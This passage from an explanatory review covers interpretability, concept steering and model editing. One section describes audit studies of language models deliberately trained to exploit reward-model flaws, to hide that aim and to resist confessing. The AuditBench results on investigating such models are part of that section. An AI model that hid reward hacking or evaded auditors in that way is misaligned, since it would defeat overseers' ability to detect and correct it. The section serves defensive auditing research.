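The team then asked 200 people to decide, using explanations, whether to recommend a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

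| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. People who used TCAV without a warning rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, so the explanations may have made them more doubtful. But they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, and did not conclusively reject it. A concept-based explanation was therefore most useful for confirming a suspicion.

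*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanations may reveal unknown misleading signals. Its method, like part of Adebayo and colleagues' work, compares explanations of models that rely on a signal with explanations of models that don't. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain some evidence of this reliance. However, a person with a single suspect model has no fault-free version to compare it with and may not recognise that evidence.

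There is little research on whether people can use such explanations. *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. Few of the studies had human participants, and researchers evaluated their methods in widely different ways. The review recommends testing explanations with users or auditors before relying on them in high-stakes settings.

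### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have trained faults into language models to test whether investigators can find them without being told what they are. In Anthropic's first test of this kind, the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden aim.

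This is a better result than in the dog-breed study, even though the investigators had no list of likely faults. But besides using sparse autoencoders, the teams could also search the training data and test the model's behaviour, so their success does not show how much the sparse autoencoder features contributed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can compare auditing methods.

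*AuditBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using 56 models with hidden behaviours. It measures how often an AI agent succeeds in investigating them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internal states sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

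Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the agent's results. When a tool displays the right concept among many others, the agent may not recognise its importance, and a person might not either. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder.

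A failed audit is hard to interpret if the model rarely shows its supposed fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in over half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model used as a control, after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. The other six might have done better with different prompts, but an investigator who found nothing in them may have failed because there was little to find. This makes *AuditBench*'s absolute success rates less certain than its comparisons between tools, since every tool was tested on the same models.

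## Changing behaviour by changing a concept

Researchers have tried a different edit for each of three faults that a diagnosis can find. If the model falsely links a concept to an answer, they can train it to drop the link. If it uses a concept that it should not use at all, they can delete the features for that concept. If a concept is too weak or too strong, they can steer the model by altering its hidden states while it runs. Each of these edits can apply to every input, whereas correcting a concept score in a bottleneck repairs one prediction.

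### Telling a model which concept to ignore

In *Right for the Right Concept* (2021), Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, to test feedback on concepts. Pictures in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training pictures, so a model can learn to rely on the grey colour and then fail on test pictures, where the cube may have any colour.

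One model first lists the size, shape, colour and material of each object in a picture, then predicts the picture's class from the list. A person can see how much each entry contributed to a prediction. If colour wrongly influenced the prediction of a class, the person states a rule against using it for that class, and further training penalises the model whenever it breaks the rule. This feedback raised accuracy on the test pictures from about 82% to 91%.

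An ordinary image network reached about 70% accuracy, and feedback on its heat maps barely helped. A heat map can highlight the cube, but the cube's grey colour and its shape occupy the same pixels, so marking pixels cannot train the network to use one and ignore the other.

The rule has to target the false link, not colour in general, because another class contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, and a model that could not use colour at all would fail on it. This kind of feedback needs no new pictures, but it needs more training and someone who has noticed the false link.

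### Deleting features from a finished classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced a method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They tested it on a classifier that used the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide whether a short biography described a nurse or a professor. Every nurse in the training set was a woman and every professor was a man, so the training labels matched gender as well as profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got 62% of the professions right, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

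The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into features, and traced the classifier's answers back to 67 of them. After reading text that activated each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features for language associated with women, and set those to zero. Accuracy rose to 88%, and the match between the classifier's answers and gender fell to 54%, close to chance. When they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with those 55 features still switched off, its accuracy reached 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

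This is a strong result for editing by meaning, since the repair required no biographies of male nurses or female professors. But the task was also favourable, because the classifier had only two possible answers and gender was irrelevant to both. A chatbot has to use gender to choose between "he" and "she", so deleting the same features from it would cause new errors.

### Steering by adding a direction

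To steer an ordinary language model, researchers first have to estimate a direction for the concept, for example by subtracting the average hidden state of passages without it from the average of passages with it. Steerling-8B already stores a direction **K** for each known concept, because its concept module uses that direction to compute the output. Madsen and colleagues scale the direction for concept *c* to length 1 and add it to the hidden state with a strength γ:

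**h** ← **h** + γ**e**_c, where **e**_c = **K**_c / ‖**K**_c‖

They do this at every position that is still blank, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. A positive γ pushes the text towards the concept and a negative γ away from it. To steer towards several concepts, they add the directions together and scale the sum to length 1.

The same γ affects some concepts more than others, because some directions line up better with the numbers the model stores for its output words. Madsen and colleagues therefore set a common target τ for the largest increase in any word's logit and work out the strength for each concept:

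γ = τ / peak(*c*), where peak(*c*) is the largest value of **e**_c·**w**_y over all words *y*

In the toy model, the direction for "France" was (1.5, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Multiplied by the stored numbers, it gives 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", so the peak is 3. With a target of 6, γ is 2. The direction for "Capital cities" gives about 2.24 for both words, so it needs a γ of about 2.7 to reach the same target.

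The formula assumes that the model adds the direction once, just before the output. In practice, the direction enters at several layers and later layers transform it, so τ puts concepts on a common scale but does not predict the final change in a logit. Deleting a concept inside the module changes each logit by exactly the stated contribution. Injecting a concept in earlier layers does not guarantee an exact change, but the rest of the network can then adapt the text to the concept.

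### Why plain subtraction promotes unrelated words

Suppressing a concept looks like the same operation in reverse. For each word *v*, the model could subtract the concept's contribution, multiplied by a strength *s*:

logit(*v*) ← logit(*v*) − *s*(**e**_c·**w**_v)

Suppressing a concept unintentionally raises the logits of many words, because the concept's contribution to those words is negative and subtracting a negative number increases the logit. For example, this would happen if someone suppressed a concept for publishing with *s* = 2.

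| Word | Contribution of the concept | Logit before | After plain subtraction | After gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "publisher" | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "garden" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "problem" | −1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Plain subtraction removes "publisher" but makes "problem", previously the least likely of the three, the model's first choice. Madsen and colleagues saw this with a real concept for academic and commercial publishing, where subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Their remedy is a gate that replaces negative contributions with zero:

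logit(*v*) ← logit(*v*) − *s* × max(0, **e**_c·**w**_v)

The gate protects words that point away from the concept but still suppresses every word that points towards it, including words unrelated to the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues also combine the gated subtraction with an ungated negative injection in the layers.

### The checkpoint that did not steer reliably

Near the end of Steerling-8B's main training run, Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how fluent and coherent the text was. A harmonic mean combined the scores, so a method could not do well by sacrificing one for the other. The prompting condition put the concept's label and description in front of the prompt.

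About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly they were injected. Where steering worked, it brought in the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the training, which never included injected directions.

They therefore added four short steering phases to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens, each labelled with the concepts it expressed. During these phases, they injected a concept's direction at the blanks where that concept belonged and applied two extra losses. One rewarded the concept module for activating the injected concept, and the other rewarded the model for giving high probability to the concept's characteristic words, because an active concept could still promote filler. They kept the ordinary language loss so that the text stayed coherent.

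| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining checkpoint | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Late pretraining checkpoint | Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Late pretraining checkpoint | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Short trial of mid-training, no steering phases | Steering | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Same trial with steering phases | Steering | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
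| Final mid-trained model | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Comparing the two short trials isolates the effect of the steering phases, which mostly improved the quality of the text. The phases slightly raised some general benchmark scores and slightly lowered others. Some of the overall improvement came from mid-training itself, since the trial without steering phases also beat the earlier checkpoint. The final model's combined score about matches the earlier checkpoint's score with prompting. But mid-training may have made prompting more effective too, so this does not show that steering works as well as prompting.

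The combined scores in the table also somewhat overstate how well steering works, because they are calculated from the average concept score and the average quality score. If one text scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scored 0 and 2, both averages and the combined score would be 1, although neither text would be useful. When Madsen and colleagues combined the scores for each text before averaging, the final model's score fell from 1.15 to 0.96.

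*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives Guide Labs' results for the public release. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered the quality score from 1.63 to 1.37. Compared with the result in the table, text quality was higher and the concept was weaker. Without steering, the model responded to the prompt "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing software. Nguyen redirected such prompts by injecting concepts such as landlord and tenant law.

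Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* reports that suppressing the concepts behind harmful outputs cut the rate of those outputs from 80% to 29%. After the edit, the model refused a request for instructions on making explosives. The drop is large for a model with no safety training, but judging the edit would also require knowing how often it worsened answers to harmless chemistry questions.

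### Correcting missed emergencies

Putting a topic into a text is easier to score than correcting a mistake. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested four methods of correcting mistakes that could injure a patient. They used 400 clinical cases, including drug interactions, allergic reactions and emergencies in pregnancy. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases dangerous and 256 harmless. To see whether a model had flagged a case as dangerous, the researchers checked its free-text reply for phrases such as "call 911". They wanted each model to flag the dangerous cases it had missed and to keep flagging those it had already caught.

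The study used version 0.1.2 of Guide Labs' software, dated 23 February 2026 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages (PyPI, 2026). The package's description page, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, identifies the model as a base model trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the main run and mid-training combined. The researchers therefore probably tested the model after mid-training, including the steering phases, although matching token counts don't prove that the weights are the same. They did not test the instruction-trained version, which is the basis of a product announced in June in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026).

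Basu and colleagues describe Steerling's whole vocabulary as medical, although medicine accounts for only 8% of it.

The researchers overwrote activations inside Steerling's concept module, at every position and every generation step, whereas Guide Labs injects directions into the model's layers. For each case, they chose 20 concepts by comparing activations between detected and missed hazards, usually of the same kind, and left the case itself out of the comparison. They did not use the concepts' names to choose them. Average activations on the chosen concepts hardly differed between the two groups, at 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

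The other three methods used Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the main results. Steerling's counts cover the 132 dangerous cases that a doctor wrote for the study, and Qwen's cover all 144.

| Model | Edit | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Chosen concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Chosen concepts raised to the high end of their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
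| Steerling-8B | Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | Sparse autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | Patching direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching the chosen concepts off worked about as well as turning them up, which suggests that they didn't control whether Steerling recognised danger. Random concepts did no worse than the chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general.

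A simple calculation supports them. Steerling normally flagged 47 of these 132 cases. If it had flagged the same share at random on a second attempt, it would have fixed about 30 misses and broken about 30 detections. Switching off random concepts gave similar numbers. Steerling could barely tell dangerous cases from harmless ones even before the edits, so they had little skill to bring out. The experiment is good evidence that these edits gave no useful control over this model's triage, but weaker evidence about a model that can do the task, or about concepts that a doctor selects by name.

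### How much did Qwen know?

Qwen seems to have the right information but not use it. A probe trained on its hidden states distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%, but Qwen's replies flagged only 45% of the dangerous cases. Basu and colleagues call this difference a gap between knowledge and action.

The true gap is probably smaller than the difference between these two numbers. Qwen's detection rate rose to 73% with a better list of phrases for recognising warnings. Many replies told the care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor, and the original list missed that wording.

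The cases may also have made the probe's task too easy. Of the 144 dangerous cases, 132 were written for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which collection a case came from would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text, so it may have classified many cases by their wording.

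The sparse autoencoder edits changed nothing. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features that differed between dangerous and harmless cases, and fixed the 20 most relevant at their average level in detected hazards. Doubling that level also had no effect. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Another possible cause is the autoencoder, which they had to train themselves on 62,662 hidden states from the same 400 cases. It used an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 units for each token, so 20 of them may have carried very little information. They acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might do better.

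The most successful edit was adding the separator vector at the last token of layer 23. This vector is the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction, but at strength 10 it fixed 19 misses and broke only 4 detections. A random direction at strength 5 broke more detections than it fixed misses, though the researchers ran out of computing time before testing one at strength 10.

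Even this edit left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The researchers calculated the vector from the same dangerous cases they tested it on, so it might help less with new ones. They also counted corrections and disruptions only among dangerous cases. A vector that made Qwen more likely to call any case dangerous would also correct misses, but it would cause false alarms that these counts leave out. The only human description of the vector is the difference used to calculate it, so its success supports steering more than editing by concept.

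Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would use the information in the hidden states without depending on a successful edit.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with asking the model in words. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions of existing sparse autoencoder features. For methods that learn from examples, they supplied 144 responses per concept, half with the concept and half without it.

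Each steered model then answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The instruction score matters because a steered model can write fluently about the concept without addressing the instruction.

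Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simply using the difference between average hidden states. Wu and colleagues' own method learns one direction for both detecting a concept and producing it. It was the only method based on hidden states that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also required some evidence that the feature could affect the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each.

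With these changes, the features performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. The labels clearly helped, but the procedure selects the features that best match some tag. A person correcting an error needs a feature for one particular concept, which may not be among those selected.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but that is no reason for a user to avoid prompting. Nguyen gives better reasons for wanting an alternative, including that other text can override a prompt and that a prompt does not reveal which internal mechanism produced the result. A fair test of the first claim would have a user try to undo each method's effect. Scores for inserting a topic do not measure whether the effect survives this.

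### Concepts that only seem unsteerable

When steering fails, the cause may be a poorly chosen direction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, including fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. To find a direction, they asked the model for its thoughts on 400 statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction that evoked the concept, such as "speak as someone afraid of marriage".

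All the prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, which introduce the model's reply, and researchers usually read the hidden state at one fixed token among them. The choice of token greatly affects how many concepts can be steered. Reading one token made about 75% of the fears steerable, while reading another made only 10% steerable. The second token worked better for moods, making 99% steerable compared with 73% for the first.

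Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, for each layer, the token that attended most to the added instruction. This raised the share of steerable concepts from 49% to 78%, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. They then replaced the yes-or-no label for each prompt with the amount of attention to the instruction, because the same instruction evokes a concept more strongly in some prompts than in others. They also steered only the layers where this attention was unusually high. These changes raised the share to about 95%.

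A failed attempt to steer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a direction for a concept. Steering can fail even when the model has the direction. Steerling computes with its concept directions, so they didn't need to be extracted, but about a third of the tested concepts still didn't respond to steering before mid-training.

### Why a correct name does not guarantee a selective edit

An edit is selective if it changes what it should and leaves everything else alone. An accurate name for a unit does not ensure a selective edit, partly because a description of when the unit is active can miss how it affects the output, as with the neuron that promotes "John". A sparse autoencoder uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it back into the hidden state. In AxBench, taking the difference between average hidden states was among the best methods for detecting concepts but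 much worse than prompting at producing them.

A direction can also affect words outside its concept. In the toy model, injecting "France" at a strength of 2 adds 6 to the logit for "Paris" and 2 to the logit for "Rome". Although the name "France" is correct, the edit also makes "Rome" more likely relative to any word the direction doesn't affect. Real models have tens of thousands of output words, and later layers may respond to the injected direction in other ways.

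Even changing a direction with no such overlap would affect too much for many corrections, because models use the same concept for several purposes. In CLEVR-Hans, for example, colour was misleading for one class but essential for another. If a model wrongly treats every complaint about a landlord as grounds for a lawsuit, suppressing the concept of landlord and tenant law would remove good advice along with the bad. The fault is in the link between two concepts, so changing the strength of either one doesn't repair it.

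An edit can also remove too little. Switching off a known concept in Steerling leaves the unknown concepts and the residual in place, and they may carry some of the same information. Checking the concept labels won't show whether they do, because those parts of the model have no labels.

Most steering tests would miss many of these side effects. Concept and fluency scores measure whether the text is on the new topic and readable, but a model could score well on both while getting unrelated facts wrong. To detect such errors, a test also needs inputs whose answers should stay the same. Basu and colleagues used the hazards that the models already detected, and counting these changed the result from 17 apparent successes to a net loss of 8. The test of the edits that moved words between roles in GPT-OSS was similarly strict, because the model had to give the right answer for the whole edited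 sentence.

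## Changing a stored fact and what follows from it

A fact links two things by a relation. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" links a tower to a city, and a person who wants to correct it has to change the link without changing what the model knows about either one. An explicit knowledge base makes this easy. It lists facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example:

- Space Needle, city, Seattle
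- Seattle, country, United States
- Paris, country, France

To find the Space Needle's country, a program looks up the tower's city and then that city's country. If an editor changes the tower's city to "Paris", the program returns France, because it derives the country again each time. The edit carries over only to conclusions that the program derives. If the knowledge base also stored "Space Needle, country, United States" as a separate entry, the edit would create a contradiction.

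A language model's weights contain no such list, but researchers have tried to rewrite single facts in them. These attempts directly test whether changing one fact also updates the facts that follow from it and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact.

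The researchers ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The second time, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. The third time, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that hidden state carried information needed for the answer.

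Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' neurons rather than from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

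### Rewriting one value

In each layer, the model multiplies the neurons' activations by a table of weights, *W*, and adds the result to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat this table as a memory. The activations for "Space Needle" are a key, **k**, and the vector that comes out is the value stored under it, **v** = *W***k**. An edit has to change *W* so that the same key produces a different value.

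Suppose keys and values have two entries each. The value (2, 0) leads to "Seattle", and (0, 2) leads to "Paris". The rows of *W* are (2, 1) and (0, 0). The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying *W* by either key gives (2, 0).

Moving the Space Needle to Paris means adding (−2, 2) to its value. The simplest edit adds this difference to every value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the Space Needle's key. The rows of *W* become (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the Space Needle's value becomes (0, 2), as intended. But the market's key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6, so the market's value becomes (0.8, 1.2), and the model now puts the market in Paris too.

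ROME limits this damage with the formula

*Ŵ* = *W* + (**v**\* − *W***k**\*)(*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

where **k**\* is the subject's key, **v**\* is the new value, and *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The factor *C*⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that other keys rarely use. In the toy memory, making the change along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the market's key, moves the Space Needle all the way to Paris and leaves the market in Seattle. With only two entries per key, some third landmark would probably suffer instead. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves more room.

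Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging the subject's activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They then search for a value that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt but hardly changes the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

In tests on thousands of false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not change, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, that figure was only 40%. However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what it says after "The iconic landmark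 in Seattle is".

### Consequences that fail to follow

These tests cover the edited fact and unrelated subjects, but not what follows from the edit. The table lists what should happen if the Space Needle moves to Paris.

| Question | Right answer after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | France | A logical consequence |
| Which river runs through the Space Needle's city? | The Seine | Combining the edit with a fact about Paris |
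| Which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris | Combining the edit with a fact that leads to the tower |
| Where is the Seattle Space Needle? | Paris | Another name for the subject |
| How tall is the Space Needle? | The same as before | Other facts about the subject |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle | Other subjects |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built from questions like the first five. A sixth kind checks that adding an answer does not erase existing ones. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not remove his sister. The researchers scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model could give before the edit.

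On GPT-2, ROME got 27% of the logical consequences right and 38% of each kind of combination. It also preserved only 38% of the other facts about the edited subject, which is surprising given its good results on similar subjects. A likely reason is that ROME uses the subject as its key, so the model retrieves the altered value whenever "Space Needle" appears in the prompt, whatever the question is about.

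When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them. It gave a reply such as "unknown" in 45% and a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. Checking only the edited fact would not reveal these failures.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results on the benchmark by putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. On the LLaMA model this beat ROME by 29 percentage points, and GPT-3 averaged 78–90% across the three parts of the benchmark. The model can then work out the consequences when asked, like a program that consults a knowledge base. But GPT-3 got only 31–69% of the logical consequences right, often because it declined to answer.

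Newer models have similar problems. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edits models that fill in blanks, as Steerling-8B does, and compares them with LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 on 100 RippleEdits edits. The fill-in-the-blanks models preserved 51–73% of other facts about the subject, while LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 preserved 41–65%. These ranges are not strictly comparable, because only successful edits counted and their number varied from 18 to 99. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict where side effects will appear. Its predictions had a 62% higher rank correlation with the observed effects than those of an earlier measure. An editor can use such predictions to choose which facts to recheck, but they don't repair those facts.

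### What counts as a correct edit?

The answer to the third question in the table is disputable. If the Space Needle is in Paris, perhaps the 1962 World's Fair took place there too, or perhaps someone moved the tower afterwards. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, but this leaves open whether both are American, both are Canadian or both come from a third country.

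This problem is less severe when an edit corrects a mistake, because the actual world then determines most of the consequences. But most benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, and Hase and colleagues cite evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief.

Even when a new fact is true, it can be unclear how a model's other beliefs should change. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The right change also depends on what else the model believes and how strong the evidence is, and an edit request that states only the new fact includes neither. A model trained on many authors' writing may not have a single set of beliefs to revise.

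Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by building an artificial world in which the correct result of every edit can be calculated. They generated sentences from 100,000 facts, with rules that made some facts depend on others. For instance, a person's likely occupation depended on where they had studied. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, to the same data. They then edited the language model with LoRA and compared it with the Bayesian model.

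The edits themselves always succeeded, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the language model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but didn't. The model was small and made mistakes with "and", "or" and "not" even before the edits, so a larger one might do better.

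A plain knowledge base would also fail this test, because an explicit store updates only those consequences for which someone has supplied a rule. It has no entry linking a certain university to a career in politics, so changing a person's university would leave their occupation unchanged. The Bayesian model updated the occupation because the researchers had specified which relations depend on which others.

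### Success rates under ordinary questioning

Weight edits are also less reliable on the edited fact itself than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to try to correct wrong answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in previous studies. ROME's rate was 58.5%, and another method's was 1%.

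The gap came mainly from the scoring. If the right answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", earlier tests supplied "Wilhelm Conrad" before checking whether the model predicted "Röntgen", so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. They also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues let a Llama-3 model stop by itself, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48%. Edited models kept repeating the answer or went on to contradict it. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

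A deployed model would need many corrections, and the methods worked poorly when edits accumulated. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models tested. A fine-tuning method averaged 40.5%, but it also ruined most answers to unrelated questions. Later edits overwrote earlier ones, as expected if facts share the same weights. The study did not test what follows from the edited facts, so its results exclude the failures that Cohen and colleagues found.

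### Keeping the facts outside the network

Another approach is to stop the model from memorising facts in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained models to look facts up in a database (*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, 2025). They later changed "Large" to "Limited" in the design's name to emphasise how little the weights are meant to memorise (*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, 2026).

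The researchers used GPT-4o to mark the facts in a sample of passages, then trained a smaller model on the results to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus. This process produced 54.6 million triples and inserted a lookup before each fact, so that "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for Napoleon's birth date, the value the database returns, and then the date in the original sentence. Training a language model on this text does not reward it for predicting the returned value. The model learns to write the query and use the result, but training does little to make it memorise the date.

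When the trained model writes a query, the database returns the value from the closest match, or "unknown" if nothing is close enough. A model with 382 million weights, trained with lookups, wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the statements. The same design trained without lookups reached 14.0%, and LLaMA2-7B, which is about 18 times larger, reached 34.0%. Scores on tests of general language understanding hardly changed.

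Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a benchmark of 200 invented authors by removing the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test detected no difference between the resulting model and one that had never learned those facts, and performance on everything else stayed the same. With a leading method that changes weights, the model lost some general ability. The conditions favoured the database because the team assumed it contained every fact about the invented authors. They argue that corrections work the same way as deletions, but in this test they did not replace any facts or check what followed from replacing them.

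Changing one entry may not be enough. The database has 8.5 million different relation names, so many must be near-synonyms, and an editor who changes "birth date" might leave "date of birth" unchanged. The consequences of a change also don't follow automatically. If the database lists the Space Needle's city and country separately, changing one leaves the other wrong. If it lists only the city, the model has to make two lookups in sequence to find the country, and Zhao and colleagues say such multi-step reasoning is outside the design's current scope.

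The strongest result so far comes from a successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Co-LMLM* replaces the written query with the model's hidden state, which the system compares with the vectors attached to stored pieces of text. Facts no longer have to be forced into triples, and the store can grow to 2.2 billion items. On a test of short factual questions, a model with 360 million weights scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score is for the model and its store together, but it shows that a very small network can answer accurately if it doesn't have to remember the facts.

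The new design makes some corrections harder. It stores an entry for every marked fact in the corpus, so a fact that appears in a hundred articles may have a hundred entries. If an editor removes the entry closest to the query, the search may return the next closest. Each entry links to its source document, which makes a wrong value easy to trace. But the query is now a list of numbers, so a person can read what the model retrieved but not the query itself. The earlier design wrote both in words.

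### What stays in the weights

With the database switched off, the 382-million-weight model's biography score fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, so its output clearly depends on the entries. But the ordinary model, which was trained to memorise facts in its weights, scored only slightly higher, at 14.0%. On a test of completing factual statements, the model without its database still got 38.5% right, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary one. Some of these answers may be good guesses, since a sentence often gives clues to a person's nationality or job. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights, and deleting a database entry does not remove it.

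For facts about particular people, places and things, an external store comes closer to the original aim than weight editing does. Its entries are discrete and readable, and changing one can change the model's answer without retraining. But this approach moves the facts out of the network and doesn't make the network's own representation of them legible.

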